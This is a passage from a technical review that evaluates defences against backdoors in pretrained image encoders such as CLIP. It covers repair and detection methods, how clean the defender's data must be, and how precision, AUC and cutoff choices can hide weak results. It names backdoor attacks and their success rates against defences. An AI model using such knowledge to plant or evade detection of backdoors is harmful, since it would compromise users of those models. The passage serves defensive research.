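Recent tests have been less favourable. *BadCLIP++* (2026), which introduces a new attack, reports that four older attacks still succeeded between 64.52% and 89.60% of the time against fine-tuning defences, including CleanCLIP. In September 2026, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that traditional attacks on STL10 pictures still succeeded 50.48% of the time on average after CleanCLIP, and 24.19% after a later variant, CleanerCLIP. Both papers promote a competing attack or defence. The amount of clean data may also explain part of the difference, since a patch still worked half the time after CleanCLIP was used with only 50,000 clean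 pairs.

*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) looks more encouraging, with 17% for CleanCLIP and 13.87% for a method that looks for the trigger and then chooses its fine-tuning data accordingly. But its CleanCLIP figures, including the clean accuracy of 57%, exactly match those in the 2023 paper, so they probably come from that paper and don't confirm its results.

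A user with labelled pictures can take the simpler option of fine-tuning the encoder as an ordinary classifier. When Bansal and colleagues did this to CLIP's image encoder with 50,000 labelled ImageNet pictures, the success rates of all four attacks fell to 0.17% or less. The fine-tuned model, however, only works as a classifier for that one task. Fine-tuning can also activate a dormant backdoor.

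### MIMIC: copying the good behaviour into a new encoder

Fine-tuning starts from the suspect encoder's weights, so traces of the backdoor can survive. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents MIMIC, a method that starts instead from a new network with random weights. Through distillation, the new network learns to imitate the suspect encoder's responses to clean pictures, which don't activate the backdoor.

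Copying the embeddings turned out not to be enough. A new encoder trained that way, with the usual contrastive loss added, still had an attack success rate of 69.04%, although it had never seen the trigger. MIMIC therefore also compares attention maps, which record where in a picture each layer responds most strongly. The total loss has three parts:

$$L = L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_{l} \beta_l\, d_l$$

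L₀ is the difference between the two encoders' embeddings, L₁ is the contrastive loss, and $d_l$ is the difference between the encoders' attention maps at layer l. The weight $\beta_l$ increases with the mutual information between that layer's output and the final embedding.

Han and colleagues prove that the information a layer carries about the embedding can only stay the same or increase from one layer to the next, and conclude that most of the good behaviour lies in the last layers. But the proof applies to any network that passes information from layer to layer, with or without a backdoor, and it does not show which layers contain good behaviour.

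The evidence for the distinction is that the measured mutual information rose through the layers for clean pictures but stayed near zero for triggered ones. A simple explanation is that triggered pictures all had almost the same embedding, which leaves little information for any layer to share. For an attack like DRUPE, whose triggered embeddings vary almost as much as clean ones, the contrast might disappear. MIMIC's main tests covered only BadEncoder and SSL-Backdoor, both with a white square as the trigger.

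Han and colleagues gave every method 2,000 clean images, equal in number to 4% of CIFAR10's training set, and averaged the results over six combinations of encoder and downstream task.

| Repair | BadEncoder: attack success | BadEncoder: clean accuracy | SSL-Backdoor: attack success | SSL-Backdoor: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.67% | 76.30% | 50.68% | 72.92% |
| Fine-tuning | 17.54% | 68.17% | 16.94% | 70.37% |
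| Fine-Pruning | 20.99% | 69.64% | 20.48% | 70.44% |
| Unlearning DECREE's pattern | 78.10% | 68.71% | 14.71% | 65.91% |
| MIMIC | 8.14% | 76.77% | 9.84% | 74.46% |

MIMIC had the lowest attack success rates and the highest clean accuracy. Its remaining 8% to 10% attack success may not reflect a surviving backdoor, because clean classifiers also assign some triggered pictures to the target. Fine-Pruning did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, so removing inactive neurons gave no benefit on these encoders, although it helped a lot with spoken digits. DECREE reliably detects BadEncoder, but its pattern helped little in repairing it.

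MIMIC also lowered the attack success rate when a quarter of the supposedly clean pictures carried the trigger. It reduced the rate from 33.29% to 11.88% against an attacker who tried to make clean and triggered pictures look alike on MIMIC's information measure.

MIMIC's clean accuracy is surprisingly high for an encoder trained from scratch on 2,000 pictures, and one of the supporting tables looks wrong. The paper reports accuracies of 72.22%, 81.33% and 75.32% on three tasks after treating a clean encoder, and gives exactly the same figures for a backdoored encoder on those tasks. This is probably a copying error, so MIMIC's effect on clean encoders remains uncertain. That effect matters to a defender who isn't sure whether an encoder has a backdoor.

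In November 2026, Jin and colleagues ran MIMIC against their dormant backdoors, but they added a clean reference encoder, which Han and colleagues did not assume the defender had. Like the Platonic Representation Defense, this set-up raises the question of whether a defender who has a clean encoder needs to repair the suspect one.

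## What data may the defender use, and how clean must it be?

MIMIC repaired encoders with 2,000 clean images, DeDe used up to 50,000 to train its decoder, and BackdoorIDS needs none. Papers often rank such methods in one results table, although a defender who can run one may be unable to run another. Here is what five of the detectors need besides the suspect encoder.

| Detector | Images | May they carry the trigger? | Other needs |
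|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | Under 10% of the encoder's training data, or an outside set; normally 1,000 images | Assumed not | The encoder's weights |
| ASSET | A verified set: 1,000 images in its own tests, 5,000 (500 for CLIP) in Hou and colleagues' tests | No | A suspect dataset to train on |
| DeDe | Up to 50,000 unlabelled images, from the training data or elsewhere | Yes, under 1% | None |
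| Platonic Representation Defense | Part of ImageNet that the attacker didn't use | Assumed not | Two trusted encoders |
| BackdoorIDS | None | Not applicable | A scaling factor of 5 or 50, depending on the model family |

ASSET uses a small clean set, but Pan and colleagues assume that the defender also has the encoder's entire training set and knows how the developer trained it. Hou and colleagues instead ran ASSET on test images that a user could gather over time.

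The Platonic Representation Defense benefits from the huge image collections used to train its two trusted encoders. The user doesn't need a copy of those collections but can't inspect them either, and an attacker who plants pictures on the web might get some of them into the collections too.

BackdoorIDS uses no images, but Huang and colleagues chose its scaling factor based on earlier experiments. They suggest that a defender who knows nothing about the attack can pick a large factor, which raises few false alarms and still catches an acceptable share of triggered images. Without triggered images, though, the defender can't measure how much the large factor lowers the detection rate.

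### Cleanliness, match and size

Auxiliary data can differ in how much of it carries the trigger, how closely it resembles the encoder's training data, and how many images it contains. If a test changes two of these at once, it can't show which one affected the result.

In practice they tend to change together. A sample of the encoder's own training data is an excellent match, but if an attacker poisoned that data, the sample will have roughly the same poison rate. Photographs from an unrelated source probably don't contain this attacker's trigger, but they may match poorly. A larger sample is also more likely to include a triggered image. If a share r of the data carries the trigger, the chance that n randomly chosen images are all clean is:

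$$(1 - r)^n$$

Carlini and Terzis backdoored a CLIP-style model at a poison rate of 0.01%. At that rate, 500 random training images have a 95% chance of all being clean, 5,000 have a 61% chance, and 50,000 have a 0.7% chance. At a rate of 1%, even 500 images have only a 0.7% chance. A developer training on web data could therefore usually get a clean set by drawing a small random sample, but only if the poison rate is very low.

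### What a few triggered images do

Slight contamination affects a clean-set method, a trigger search and a decoder in different ways.

ASSET lowers a loss on the clean set and raises the same loss on the suspect set. Suppose a share q of the "clean" set and a share p of the suspect set carry the trigger. If T is the average loss on triggered images and C the average loss on clean ones, the simple version of ASSET minimises:

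$$\big[qT + (1-q)C\big] - \big[pT + (1-p)C\big] = -(p - q)(T - C)$$

Training pushes T above C with a strength proportional to p − q. If 1% of the suspect images carry the trigger, five triggered images in a clean set of 1,000 halve that strength, and ten reduce it to zero. With more than ten, training would push in the opposite direction and raise the loss on clean images. ASSET's inner loop amplifies the signal, but it compares the same two sets, so it would probably fail at about the same point. For the same reason, a random sample of the suspect data can serve as the clean set only if it happens to contain a smaller proportion of triggered images than the suspect data as a whole.

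The nearest experiments used classifiers. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, slipped bad examples into the clean sets of several defences.

| Defence and measure | Bad images in the clean set | Result with a clean set | Result with the bad images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, poisoned images caught | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD, AUC | 10 of 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.628 |
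| Neural Cleanse repair, attack success | 30 of 1,000 | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| I-BAU repair, attack success | 8 of 1,000 | 12.58% | 81.82% |

The frequency detector looks for traces that triggers leave in an image's frequencies. A single triggered image made it do far worse than the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because it had learned to treat the trigger as normal. A fifth defence, for training on mislabelled data, lost about nine percentage points of accuracy when 20 of its 100 trusted labels were wrong. According to the paper's abstract, less than 1% contamination is enough to cause dramatic damage, but only one of these five results, I-BAU's, involves so little.

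In this experiment, Neural Cleanse found a pattern, stamped it on some of the clean images and trained the classifier further to unlearn the link between the trigger and the target. Zeng and colleagues explain that training on the poisoned images reinforces that link. I-BAU stamps fewer images, so fewer poisoned ones can outweigh them. The damage they describe happens during the repair, and the experiment doesn't show that trigger inversion, the search for the pattern, had failed.

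Slight poisoning of the defender's data should do little harm to a trigger search like DECREE's. A backdoored encoder already gives a triggered image the embedding that the search is trying to produce for the other images. In a batch of 128 images, one triggered image takes part in only 255 of the 16,384 pairs that DECREE averages, or 1.6%, and its influence would tend to help the search. If every image carried the trigger, DECREE might need no pattern and would rightly flag the encoder. A clean encoder treats a triggered image like any other photograph with a patch on it.

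This reasoning has not been tested directly, and accounts differ on which images DECREE receives. Feng and colleagues call for clean images, while Hou and colleagues describe DECREE's image set as containing triggered samples.

The damage that triggered images do to DeDe's decoder depends mainly on their share of the images in the region of the embedding space they map to, so the same overall rate of 1% could do a lot of damage or hardly any.

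None of the papers on these five detectors appears to raise the poison rate of the auxiliary data step by step. Hou and colleagues, who allow rates below 1%, don't say how many triggered images, if any, the auxiliary data contained in each test. Zeng and colleagues' table gives only one level of contamination for each defence, so it can't show where performance starts to fall.

Some methods tolerate many more triggered images. Beatrix still worked with 5 in a set of 30, probably because it relies on medians, which change little when a minority of values are unusual. MIMIC still worked when a quarter of its images were triggered. The fragility that Zeng and colleagues found therefore isn't universal, and a defender would need to know how much contamination their particular method tolerates.

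### Can anyone verify that a set is clean?

Pan and colleagues suggest that people or programs could screen the clean set that ASSET uses. Several months earlier, Zeng, Pan and others had found that neither people nor programs did this reliably.

People were good at spotting poisoned images with the wrong label, such as a cat labelled "airplane", though they still missed many. When the attacker had altered only the image, they did about as well as random selection. This suggests that manual review would work poorly for self-supervised learning, where images have no labels to check. A reviewer might notice a visible patch, but not CTRL's faint pattern. Captioned images are more promising, because a reviewer can see that a photograph of a cat has been captioned as an airplane.

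Programs for selecting clean images gave erratic results. One kept the images closest to a typical picture of each class, which it reconstructed from a model trained on the poisoned data. Against the Narcissus attack, its selection was 0% clean, while a random selection would have been 90% clean. The model had presumably learned the trigger as a typical feature of the class.

Zeng and colleagues' own program, Meta-Sift, relies on poisoned images following a different pattern from clean ones. It splits the data so that a model trained on one part makes many errors on the other. They report that it selected completely clean sets under a wide range of attacks. But it measures errors against labels, so a defender couldn't apply it directly to the unlabelled images used to train an encoder. It may be easier to take new photographs, or use a collection that the attacker is unlikely to have tampered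 with, than to clean a suspect one.

### Images from another source

DECREE works well even with images from outside the encoder's training data. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so Feng and colleagues scanned all their CLIP encoders using images from elsewhere, and DECREE detected 69 of the 72 backdoored ones. They argue that the choice of images hardly matters because the attack depends on the link between the trigger and the target's embedding. The search uses the images only as backgrounds on which to stamp its pattern.

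A decoder has more to learn from its training images, and it can't learn about a region of the embedding space if none of the images map to it. Hou and colleagues tested this by training DeDe either on images from the dataset used to insert the backdoor or on STL10, which they treat as out-of-distribution data. The table gives the AUC for each training set, on test sets where half or 1% of the images contain the trigger.

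| Attack | Half triggered, matching data | Half triggered, STL10 | 1% triggered, matching data | 1% triggered, STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.978 | 0.983 |
| CTRL | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.853 |
| DRUPE | 0.997 | 0.976 | 0.998 | 0.979 |
| Early CLIP backdoor | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| BadCLIP | 0.925 | 0.798 | 0.903 | 0.936 |

Switching to STL10 made little difference in most rows. DeDe did slightly worse on DRUPE and slightly better on BadEncoder. The improvement could be random variation, or STL10 could have been cleaner than the matching data.

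For BadCLIP, STL10 lowered the AUC from 0.925 to 0.798 in the balanced test but raised it from 0.903 to 0.936 in the test with 1% triggered. In the balanced test, the detection rate also fell from 85.0% to 72.1%, and the false positive rate rose from 14.9% to 27.9%.

The proportion of triggered images shouldn't affect AUC except by chance. With about 100 triggered images, as in the 1% test, the standard error of an AUC in this range is roughly 0.02 to 0.03. Chance could therefore explain the small improvement from 0.903 to 0.936, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between STL10's two results, 0.798 and 0.936. Something else probably differed, such as the training run that produced the decoder. Hou and colleagues report only one result per setting, so it is unclear whether mismatched data hurts DeDe on BadCLIP.

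STL10 also tests only a mild mismatch. It shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR10, and its pictures come from ImageNet, the matching dataset for the two CLIP attacks. Resolution may be the bigger difference, because STL10 pictures are 96 × 96 pixels and the experimenters had to enlarge them for CLIP, which leaves them blurry. Testing with medical scans or satellite photographs would show much more clearly how much mismatch DeDe can tolerate in its auxiliary data.

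There is even less evidence for the Platonic Representation Defense. In their main tests, Chen and colleagues trained and tested it on different parts of ImageNet. They also trained a version on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and report that it remained effective on ImageNet. But that version changed both the training data and the comparison, because it compares the suspect embedding with a caption instead of with other encoders' embeddings of the picture.

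### How many images are enough?

Feng and colleagues varied the size of DECREE's image set. On backdoored CIFAR10 encoders, the pattern it found scored 0.034 with 50 images, 0.035 with 100 and 0.037 with 1,000, all far below the cutoff of 0.1. They didn't include clean encoders in the comparison. With fewer images, a pattern has fewer embeddings to bring together, so a smaller pattern might succeed even in a clean encoder and cause a false alarm.

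Hou and colleagues gave ASSET 5,000 clean images for the encoders trained by contrastive learning on images alone, but only 500 for CLIP, so the effect of the clean set's size can't be separated from the effect of the encoder type. The smaller set may have contributed to ASSET's near-chance result on the early CLIP backdoor.

Different groups have given DeDe different data. Hou and colleagues used 50,000 images for the DRUPE encoder. Huang and colleagues used STL10 because they assumed the defender had no access to the training data. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a DeDe decoder on 100,000 clean ImageNet images. Differences in their results could come from the data as easily as from the detector.

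### The classifier's training data

A user who builds a classifier on the encoder also needs labelled images, and if some of them contain the trigger, this can change how strong an attack appears. Hou and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR10. The table gives the attack success rate before any defence.

| Encoder | Classifier trained on clean images | Classifier trained with 1% triggered images |
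|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 10.2% | 18.8% |
| BadCLIP | 11.7% | 98.3% |

The BadCLIP encoder alone adds 1.5 percentage points to the baseline, and the triggered training images alone add 8.6. Together they add 88.1. (The comparison is approximate because Hou and colleagues give one baseline for all five attacks, although the encoders differ in design.)

A likely explanation is that the encoder gives triggered images a distinctive embedding that doesn't lie near the target class. A classifier trained on clean images wouldn't learn to connect that embedding with the target. If 1% of the training images carry the trigger and the target's label, the classifier can learn the connection.

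The 98.3% therefore describes an attacker who can tamper with both the encoder and the user's labelled data.

When DeDe filtered both the training and the test images, BadCLIP's success rate fell from 98.3% to 30.5%. That is still higher than the 11.7% for a user who trained on clean images and used no detector. DeDe removed about 78% of the difference between 98.3% and 11.7%.

A filter could push the attack success rate below both 11.7% and the 10.2% baseline, because a triggered test image that the filter flags counts as a failed attack. With CTRL, DeDe lowered the rate from 95.4% with the poisoned training set to 4.8%, while using the clean training set lowered it only to 63.8%. Reporting results for filtering only the training images, and then only the test images, would show how much each step lowers the rate.

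Hou and colleagues report nearly the same BadCLIP results on two other datasets. On traffic signs, the success rates were 98.59% with poisoned training data, 11.69% with clean data and 30.60% with DeDe. On house numbers, they were 98.01%, 11.57% and 30.51%. This is surprising because the traffic sign dataset has 43 classes and the other two datasets have ten. For undefended classifiers trained on poisoned data, the tables also give the same clean accuracy on all three datasets, 73.9% for CTRL and 85.6% for DRUPE. Some of these numbers are probably copying errors, so the extra datasets add less support than they seem to.

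Huang and colleagues trained their classifiers for BadEncoder and DRUPE on clean images, so their success rates reflect the encoder's backdoor alone. Training on poisoned data instead makes little difference for BadEncoder. Hou and colleagues measured success rates of 100.0% with poisoned data and 99.9% with clean data. For BadCLIP, whether the attack works at all depends on which data is used.

### A fair comparison

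A fair test would give every detector the same pool of images and let each use as many of them as it can. For example, BackdoorIDS could use the pool to choose its scaling factor. If one detector also gets labels or trusted encoders, the others should have access to them too, or the results should appear separately.

The experimenters should state where the images came from, who checked them and how. They could then vary one property at a time:

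- Poison rate: 0%, 0.1% and 1%, using the trigger of the attack under test.
- Source: the encoder's own training collection, a similar one such as STL10, and a distant one such as satellite photographs.
- Size: 1,000 and 50,000 images.

Tests of model-level detectors need to include clean encoders as well as backdoored ones in every data condition, because poor data could make a detector flag every encoder. Experimenters who test on a downstream classifier should report results with both clean and slightly poisoned labelled images.

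Each condition also needs repeated runs. Huang and colleagues ran BackdoorIDS with ten random masking orders on the BadCLIP ViT, and its detection rate stayed between 95.04% and 96.48%. The masking order made little difference on that encoder, but the test doesn't show how well the detector would work on another encoder with the same kind of backdoor. DeDe and ASSET have more sources of variation because each run trains a new network on a particular sample of images.

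Testing all 18 combinations five times each would take 90 runs. DeDe's decoder took 71.5 minutes to train on 50,000 images. If training time is proportional to the number of images, training 90 decoders would take about 55 hours per encoder on one RTX 4090 graphics card. DECREE takes 20 seconds per scan, so 90 scans would take half an hour.

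## How are detectors scored, and what can the scores hide?

A detector can catch nearly every triggered picture and still raise mostly false alarms, because clean pictures usually far outnumber triggered ones. Published scores often hide this. They also depend on choices that are easy to miss in a results table, such as where the experimenters set the cutoff and how they counted rejected pictures.

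### How many alarms are right

Huang and colleagues found that BackdoorIDS caught 95.78% of triggered pictures and flagged 17.38% of clean ones when tested on BadEncoder. Suppose a service uses a detector with those rates on 10,000 pictures, and 5% of them carry the trigger, as in that test. The detector catches 479 of the 500 triggered pictures but also flags 1,651 of the 9,500 clean ones, so only 22% of the pictures it flags carry the trigger.

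That percentage falls quickly as triggers become rarer.

| Share of pictures with the trigger | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,789 | 869 | 85% |
| 5% | 479 | 1,651 | 22% |
| 1% | 96 | 1,721 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,736 | 0.5% |

The share of alarms that are right is called precision. If π is the share of pictures with the trigger, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then:

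$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi) F}$$

When triggers are rare, precision depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. If 0.1% of pictures contain a trigger, catching all of them instead of 95.78% would raise precision only from 0.55% to 0.57%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 17.38% to about 0.1%. Every alarm is false when nobody is attacking the service, which may be the usual situation.

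A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the example with 5% triggered, the detector accepts 7,870 pictures, and only 21 of them carry the trigger. The share of triggered pictures that reach the model therefore falls from 5% to 0.27%. Such a detector might suit a service that can tolerate turning away a sixth of its clean pictures, but it might not suit one that has a person check every alarm, especially if the trigger is too faint for that person to see.

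Pan and colleagues, who developed ASSET, report that it caught 97.4% of CTRL's triggered images and flagged 0.69% of the clean ones, a much lower false positive rate than BackdoorIDS had. At those rates, 88% of alarms would be correct if 5% of images were triggered, but only 12% would be if 0.1% were. The two detectors' results aren't directly comparable, because ASSET was cleaning a training set and had 1,000 clean images to learn from.

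### What AUC leaves out

AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff or on the proportion of triggered pictures, so a defender can't use it to predict how many alarms will be false.

Two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of triggered pictures when few false alarms are allowed. In an invented example, both detectors have an AUC of 0.95. The first scores 90% of triggered pictures above every clean one and does no better than chance on the rest, so its AUC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The second scores every triggered picture above 95% of the clean ones but below the other 5%. If the defender can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of clean pictures, the first detector catches about 90% of triggered pictures and the second catches none.

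AUC can also help a reader check the other figures. At any cutoff, a share 1 − T of the triggered pictures scores below it and a share F of the clean ones scores above it. The detector has ranked all pairs of these pictures the wrong way round, so:

$$\mathrm{AUC} \le 1 - F(1 - T)$$

For ASSET on CTRL, with 1% of pictures triggered, Hou and colleagues report a true positive rate of 31.1%, a false positive rate of 91.0% and an AUC of 0.799. A detector with those two rates can have an AUC of at most 0.373. The paper probably has the rates swapped, because a true positive rate of 91.0% and a false positive rate of 31.1% would be close to the 89.6% and 30.2% in its balanced test.

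### How the cutoff was chosen

True and false positive rates depend on the cutoff, so it matters whether a defender could have chosen the same one. Feng and colleagues used a single cutoff of 0.1 for all their encoders. ASSET derives its cutoff from the suspect data without using labels. Pan and colleagues point out that some earlier methods assume the defender knows the poison rate and flag a fixed number of images, although the rate is hard to estimate accurately in practice.

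A defender could follow DeDe's stated rule, which flags a picture if its reconstruction error is more than 1.5 times the training average. But the results in the balanced test don't appear to come from that rule. The table gives the share of triggered pictures that DeDe missed and the share of clean pictures it flagged, first with auxiliary data that matched the dataset used to insert the backdoor and then with STL10.

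| Attack | Missed, matching data | False alarms, matching data | Missed, STL10 | False alarms, STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 6.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% | 2.83% |
| CTRL | 12.8% | 12.8% | 11.9% | 13.3% |
| DRUPE | 2.4% | 2.4% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Early CLIP backdoor | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BadCLIP | 15.0% | 14.9% | 27.9% | 27.9% |

The two rates agree to within about 0.1 percentage points in nine of the ten results. The matches on the early CLIP backdoor aren't evidence either way, because the detector made no errors there. The other seven would be a remarkable coincidence if the detector followed the stated rule, which uses no test pictures. When half the pictures in a test set carry the trigger, the two rates are equal if and only if the detector flags half of all the pictures. An experimenter who knew the mixture could produce this pattern by flagging the half with the largest errors.

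The test in which 1% of the pictures had triggers supports the same conclusion. For CTRL and BadCLIP, with either set of auxiliary data, the reported rates imply that DeDe flagged about 20% of all the pictures. A cutoff based on training error would probably have flagged a different share in each of these four cases, because each used a different encoder-decoder pair.

Judging from their results, Hou and colleagues probably set the cutoff from the test scores. The paper describes its rates as the default result from scikit-learn, a Python library, but the library's standard function lists the rates at many cutoffs and leaves the choice to the user. The appendix describes separating the two groups with a threshold but doesn't give its value. The released code might show how the cutoff was chosen.

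If the inference is right, DeDe's AUCs are unaffected, but its true and false positive rates come from a cutoff that a defender couldn't have found without knowing something about which inputs were poisoned. The tables also wouldn't show how well DeDe works with its own rule for choosing a cutoff. ASSET's rates don't follow the same pattern, so comparing the two detectors' rates partly means comparing two ways of choosing a cutoff.

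A defender who has only clean pictures can still aim for a particular false positive rate by scoring the pictures and setting the cutoff so that, say, 1% of them exceed it. Very low rates require many pictures, because with 1,000 clean pictures, a cutoff meant to flag 0.1% depends on a single picture. If a detector then raises no false alarms on n clean pictures, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean pictures, more than the 1,900 in Huang and colleagues' test on LLaVA-1.5.

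BackdoorIDS has no final cutoff, so the defender has to adjust its other settings. On BadEncoder, replacing the default grid with a coarser 8 × 8 one lowered the true positive rate from 95.78% to 91.26% and the false positive rate from 17.38% to 12.74%. If 5% of pictures were triggered, this change would raise precision from 22% to 27% on BadEncoder and from 16% to 41% on the BadCLIP ViT. The default grid catches more triggered pictures, but a user who wants fewer false alarms might well prefer the coarser one.

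### How to count rejected pictures

A detector that rejects every picture has an attack success rate of zero, because each rejected triggered picture counts as a failed attack. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless the paper also reports what happened to the clean pictures, which can be counted in at least two ways.

Huang and colleagues count rejected clean pictures as errors, which lowers clean accuracy on BadEncoder from 79.11% to 65.69%. BackdoorIDS accepted 82.62% of the clean pictures, so the classifier must have labelled about 79.5% of the accepted ones correctly (65.69/82.62). A paper that left out the rejected pictures could have reported a slight rise in clean accuracy.

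The next table compares the two methods, with two deliberately useless detectors added.

| Detector on BadEncoder | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, rejections count as errors | Clean accuracy, accepted pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| BackdoorIDS | 4.5% | 65.7% | 79.5% |
| Rejects 90% of pictures at random | 9.9% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | Undefined |

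(BackdoorIDS missed only 4.22% of the triggered pictures, so its attack success rate should be at most 4.22%. The reported 4.53% may come from a different run.)

By the last column, random rejection costs nothing. It looks like a strong defence that reduces attack success by 90% and leaves accuracy unchanged.

Hou and colleagues state that flagged triggered pictures count as failed attacks, but they don't give a rule for flagged clean ones. Their figures suggest that they left flagged clean pictures out of the clean accuracy calculation. ASSET flagged 27.6% of clean pictures on DRUPE. If those had counted as errors, clean accuracy could have been at most 72.4%, but the paper reports 85.9%. The same calculation for ASSET on BadCLIP gives a maximum of 50.6%, but the paper reports 81.1%. These comparisons assume that they used similar cutoffs for detection and for filtering the classifier's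 data.

For the same reason, DeDe's clean accuracy hardly moved. On BadCLIP, it fell from 82.8% without a defence to 81.6% with DeDe. If DeDe rejected 14.9% of clean pictures and the 81.6% covers only those it accepted, Huang and colleagues' scoring method would give about 69%. BackdoorIDS's drop from 79.11% to 65.69% therefore doesn't show that it harms clean accuracy more than DeDe does.

Counting a rejection as an error makes sense if the user gets no answer, but it is too harsh if a person or a second model can handle the rejected pictures. Leaving rejections out is reasonable as long as the paper also reports how many clean pictures the detector accepted.

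ASSET's detection rate and attack success rate conflict on BadCLIP, as they do on BadEncoder. ASSET flagged 99.8% of triggered pictures in the balanced test, but the reported attack success rate is 97.4%. Hou and colleagues explain that a backdoor in CLIP still works if a few triggered pictures get through the filter. That could explain how a classifier trained on the filtered pictures learned the trigger, but not how the attack succeeded on test pictures that ASSET had rejected.

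### Baselines used outside their purpose

Hou and colleagues compared DeDe with an existing method, or baseline, called DECREE. DeDe classifies individual pictures and DECREE classifies whole encoders, so they first had to adapt DECREE to score pictures. They measured the distance between the pattern DECREE had recovered and the same area of each test picture, and used that distance as the picture's score.

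The converted detector had an AUC of 0.362 on BadEncoder, 0.344 on DRUPE and 0.348 on the early CLIP backdoor. All three are worse than guessing. Reversing the BadEncoder scores would give an AUC of 0.638, so they contain some information but tend to rank cases in the wrong order.

One possible reason is that DECREE's recovered pattern only has to have the same effect on the encoder as the real trigger, and doesn't have to look like it. Suppose the pattern is mostly mid-grey, with a brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the trigger is a white square with a brightness of 1. The trigger then differs from the pattern by 0.5, while an ordinary patch of photograph with a brightness of 0.4 differs by only 0.1. A clean picture would therefore resemble the pattern more than a triggered one would.

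Hou and colleagues mark the BadEncoder and early CLIP results with an asterisk to show that DECREE correctly identified both encoders as backdoored. The low scores measure how well it performs a different task. Chen and colleagues, who developed DEFUSE, list an AUC of 0.95 for DECREE on the early CLIP backdoor, so the conversion or the test conditions must affect the score a great deal.

Hou and colleagues designed DeDe to flag pictures, but Chen and colleagues used its decoder to correct embeddings when they included it as a baseline in their paper on the Platonic Defense. They conclude that DeDe reduces attack success "by sacrificing most clean accuracy", and they report an average clean accuracy of about 30% across seven attacks, using their own implementation. The loss of accuracy may be due more to the adaptation than to DeDe's quality as a detector.

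### Unequal tuning

A baseline can be scored more or less generously than its rivals, even when it is used for the task it was designed for. Hou and colleagues reported ASSET's best AUC from ten rounds of training, which favours ASSET. If the ten AUCs varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best would be about 0.08 above the average. Successive rounds of training aren't independent, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

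DeDe used special settings for CTRL and reached an AUC of 0.912, compared with 0.799 for ASSET. The paper doesn't report DeDe's result on CTRL with its default settings, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the special settings.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of ASSET with other detectors "might not be fair". They gave the same 1,000 clean images to every method that could use them, but two of the baselines couldn't. In the tests on classifiers, some baselines also had labels that ASSET did without. The first difference favors ASSET and the second favors the baselines, so a reader can't simply correct the results for them.

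### Half the pictures or one in a hundred

A balanced test set contains many triggered pictures, so it estimates the true positive rate with little random error, but it makes precision look much better than it would be in use. Hou and colleagues tested with both a balanced set and one in which 1% of pictures were triggered, and their results on BadCLIP show that the choice can matter a lot.

| Detector | Pictures with the trigger | AUC | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
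|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 50% | 0.773 | 99.8% | 49.4% | 67% |
| ASSET | 1% | 0.943 | 100% | 25.0% | 4% |
| DeDe | 50% | 0.925 | 85.0% | 14.9% | 85% |
| DeDe | 1% | 0.903 | 84.0% | 19.4% | 4% |

DeDe has a higher AUC than ASSET in the balanced test, but a lower one in the other. Between the two tests, ASSET's AUC improves while its precision falls from 67% to 4%.

ASSET trains a new network on the suspect data, and Hou and colleagues gave that data the same proportion of triggered pictures as the test set. The two rows for ASSET therefore describe two different networks.

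Hou and colleagues conclude that ASSET is sensitive to the poison rate. That may be true, but on BadEncoder its AUC moved the other way, falling from 0.978 in the balanced test to 0.901 with 1% triggered. Each setting has only one reported result and training is unstable, so the differences could also come from variation between training runs. The gap of 0.17 on BadCLIP is too large to come from the choice of test pictures alone.

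The 1% test may also differ slightly from its description. It should contain 100 triggered pictures out of 10,000, so every true positive rate should be a whole number of percent. Three of DeDe's rates are 98.5%, 96.5% and 95.5%, which are possible with 200 triggered pictures but not with 100.

Pan and colleagues studied poison rates more thoroughly, using classifiers trained on 50,000 labelled CIFAR10 images. The table shows how many images with a patch trigger remained after each method cleaned the training set. One method, Confusion Training, adds clean images with random labels, which makes it hard for the model to learn anything except the trigger.

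| Triggered images at the start | Left by Activation Clustering | Left by Confusion Training | Left by ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (0.05%) | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| 500 (1%) | 416 | 0 | 17 |
| 2,500 (5%) | 238 | 20 | 13 |
| 10,000 (20%) | 1,086 | 16 | 7 |
| 25,000 (50%) | 774 | 25,000 | 4 |

Confusion Training is the best of the three at a 1% poison rate but removes nothing at 50%. Pan and colleagues suspect that its settings were tuned for low poison rates. Activation Clustering misses most of the triggered images at 1% but only about 3% of them at 50%, as expected, since it needs enough triggered images to form a group. A paper that tested only one poison rate could have ranked any of several methods first, depending on the rate it chose.

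The number of triggered images a detector misses also matters. Pan and colleagues found that about 30 remaining triggered images were enough for an attack success rate above 30%. By that standard, Activation Clustering fails at 50% even though it removes 97% of the triggered images.

### What a report should contain

A reader could compare detectors much more easily if each paper reported the following:

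- The true positive rate at fixed false positive rates, such as 1% and 0.1%, with the number of clean pictures behind each figure. A single pair of rates at each method's default cutoff doesn't allow a comparison when both rates differ.
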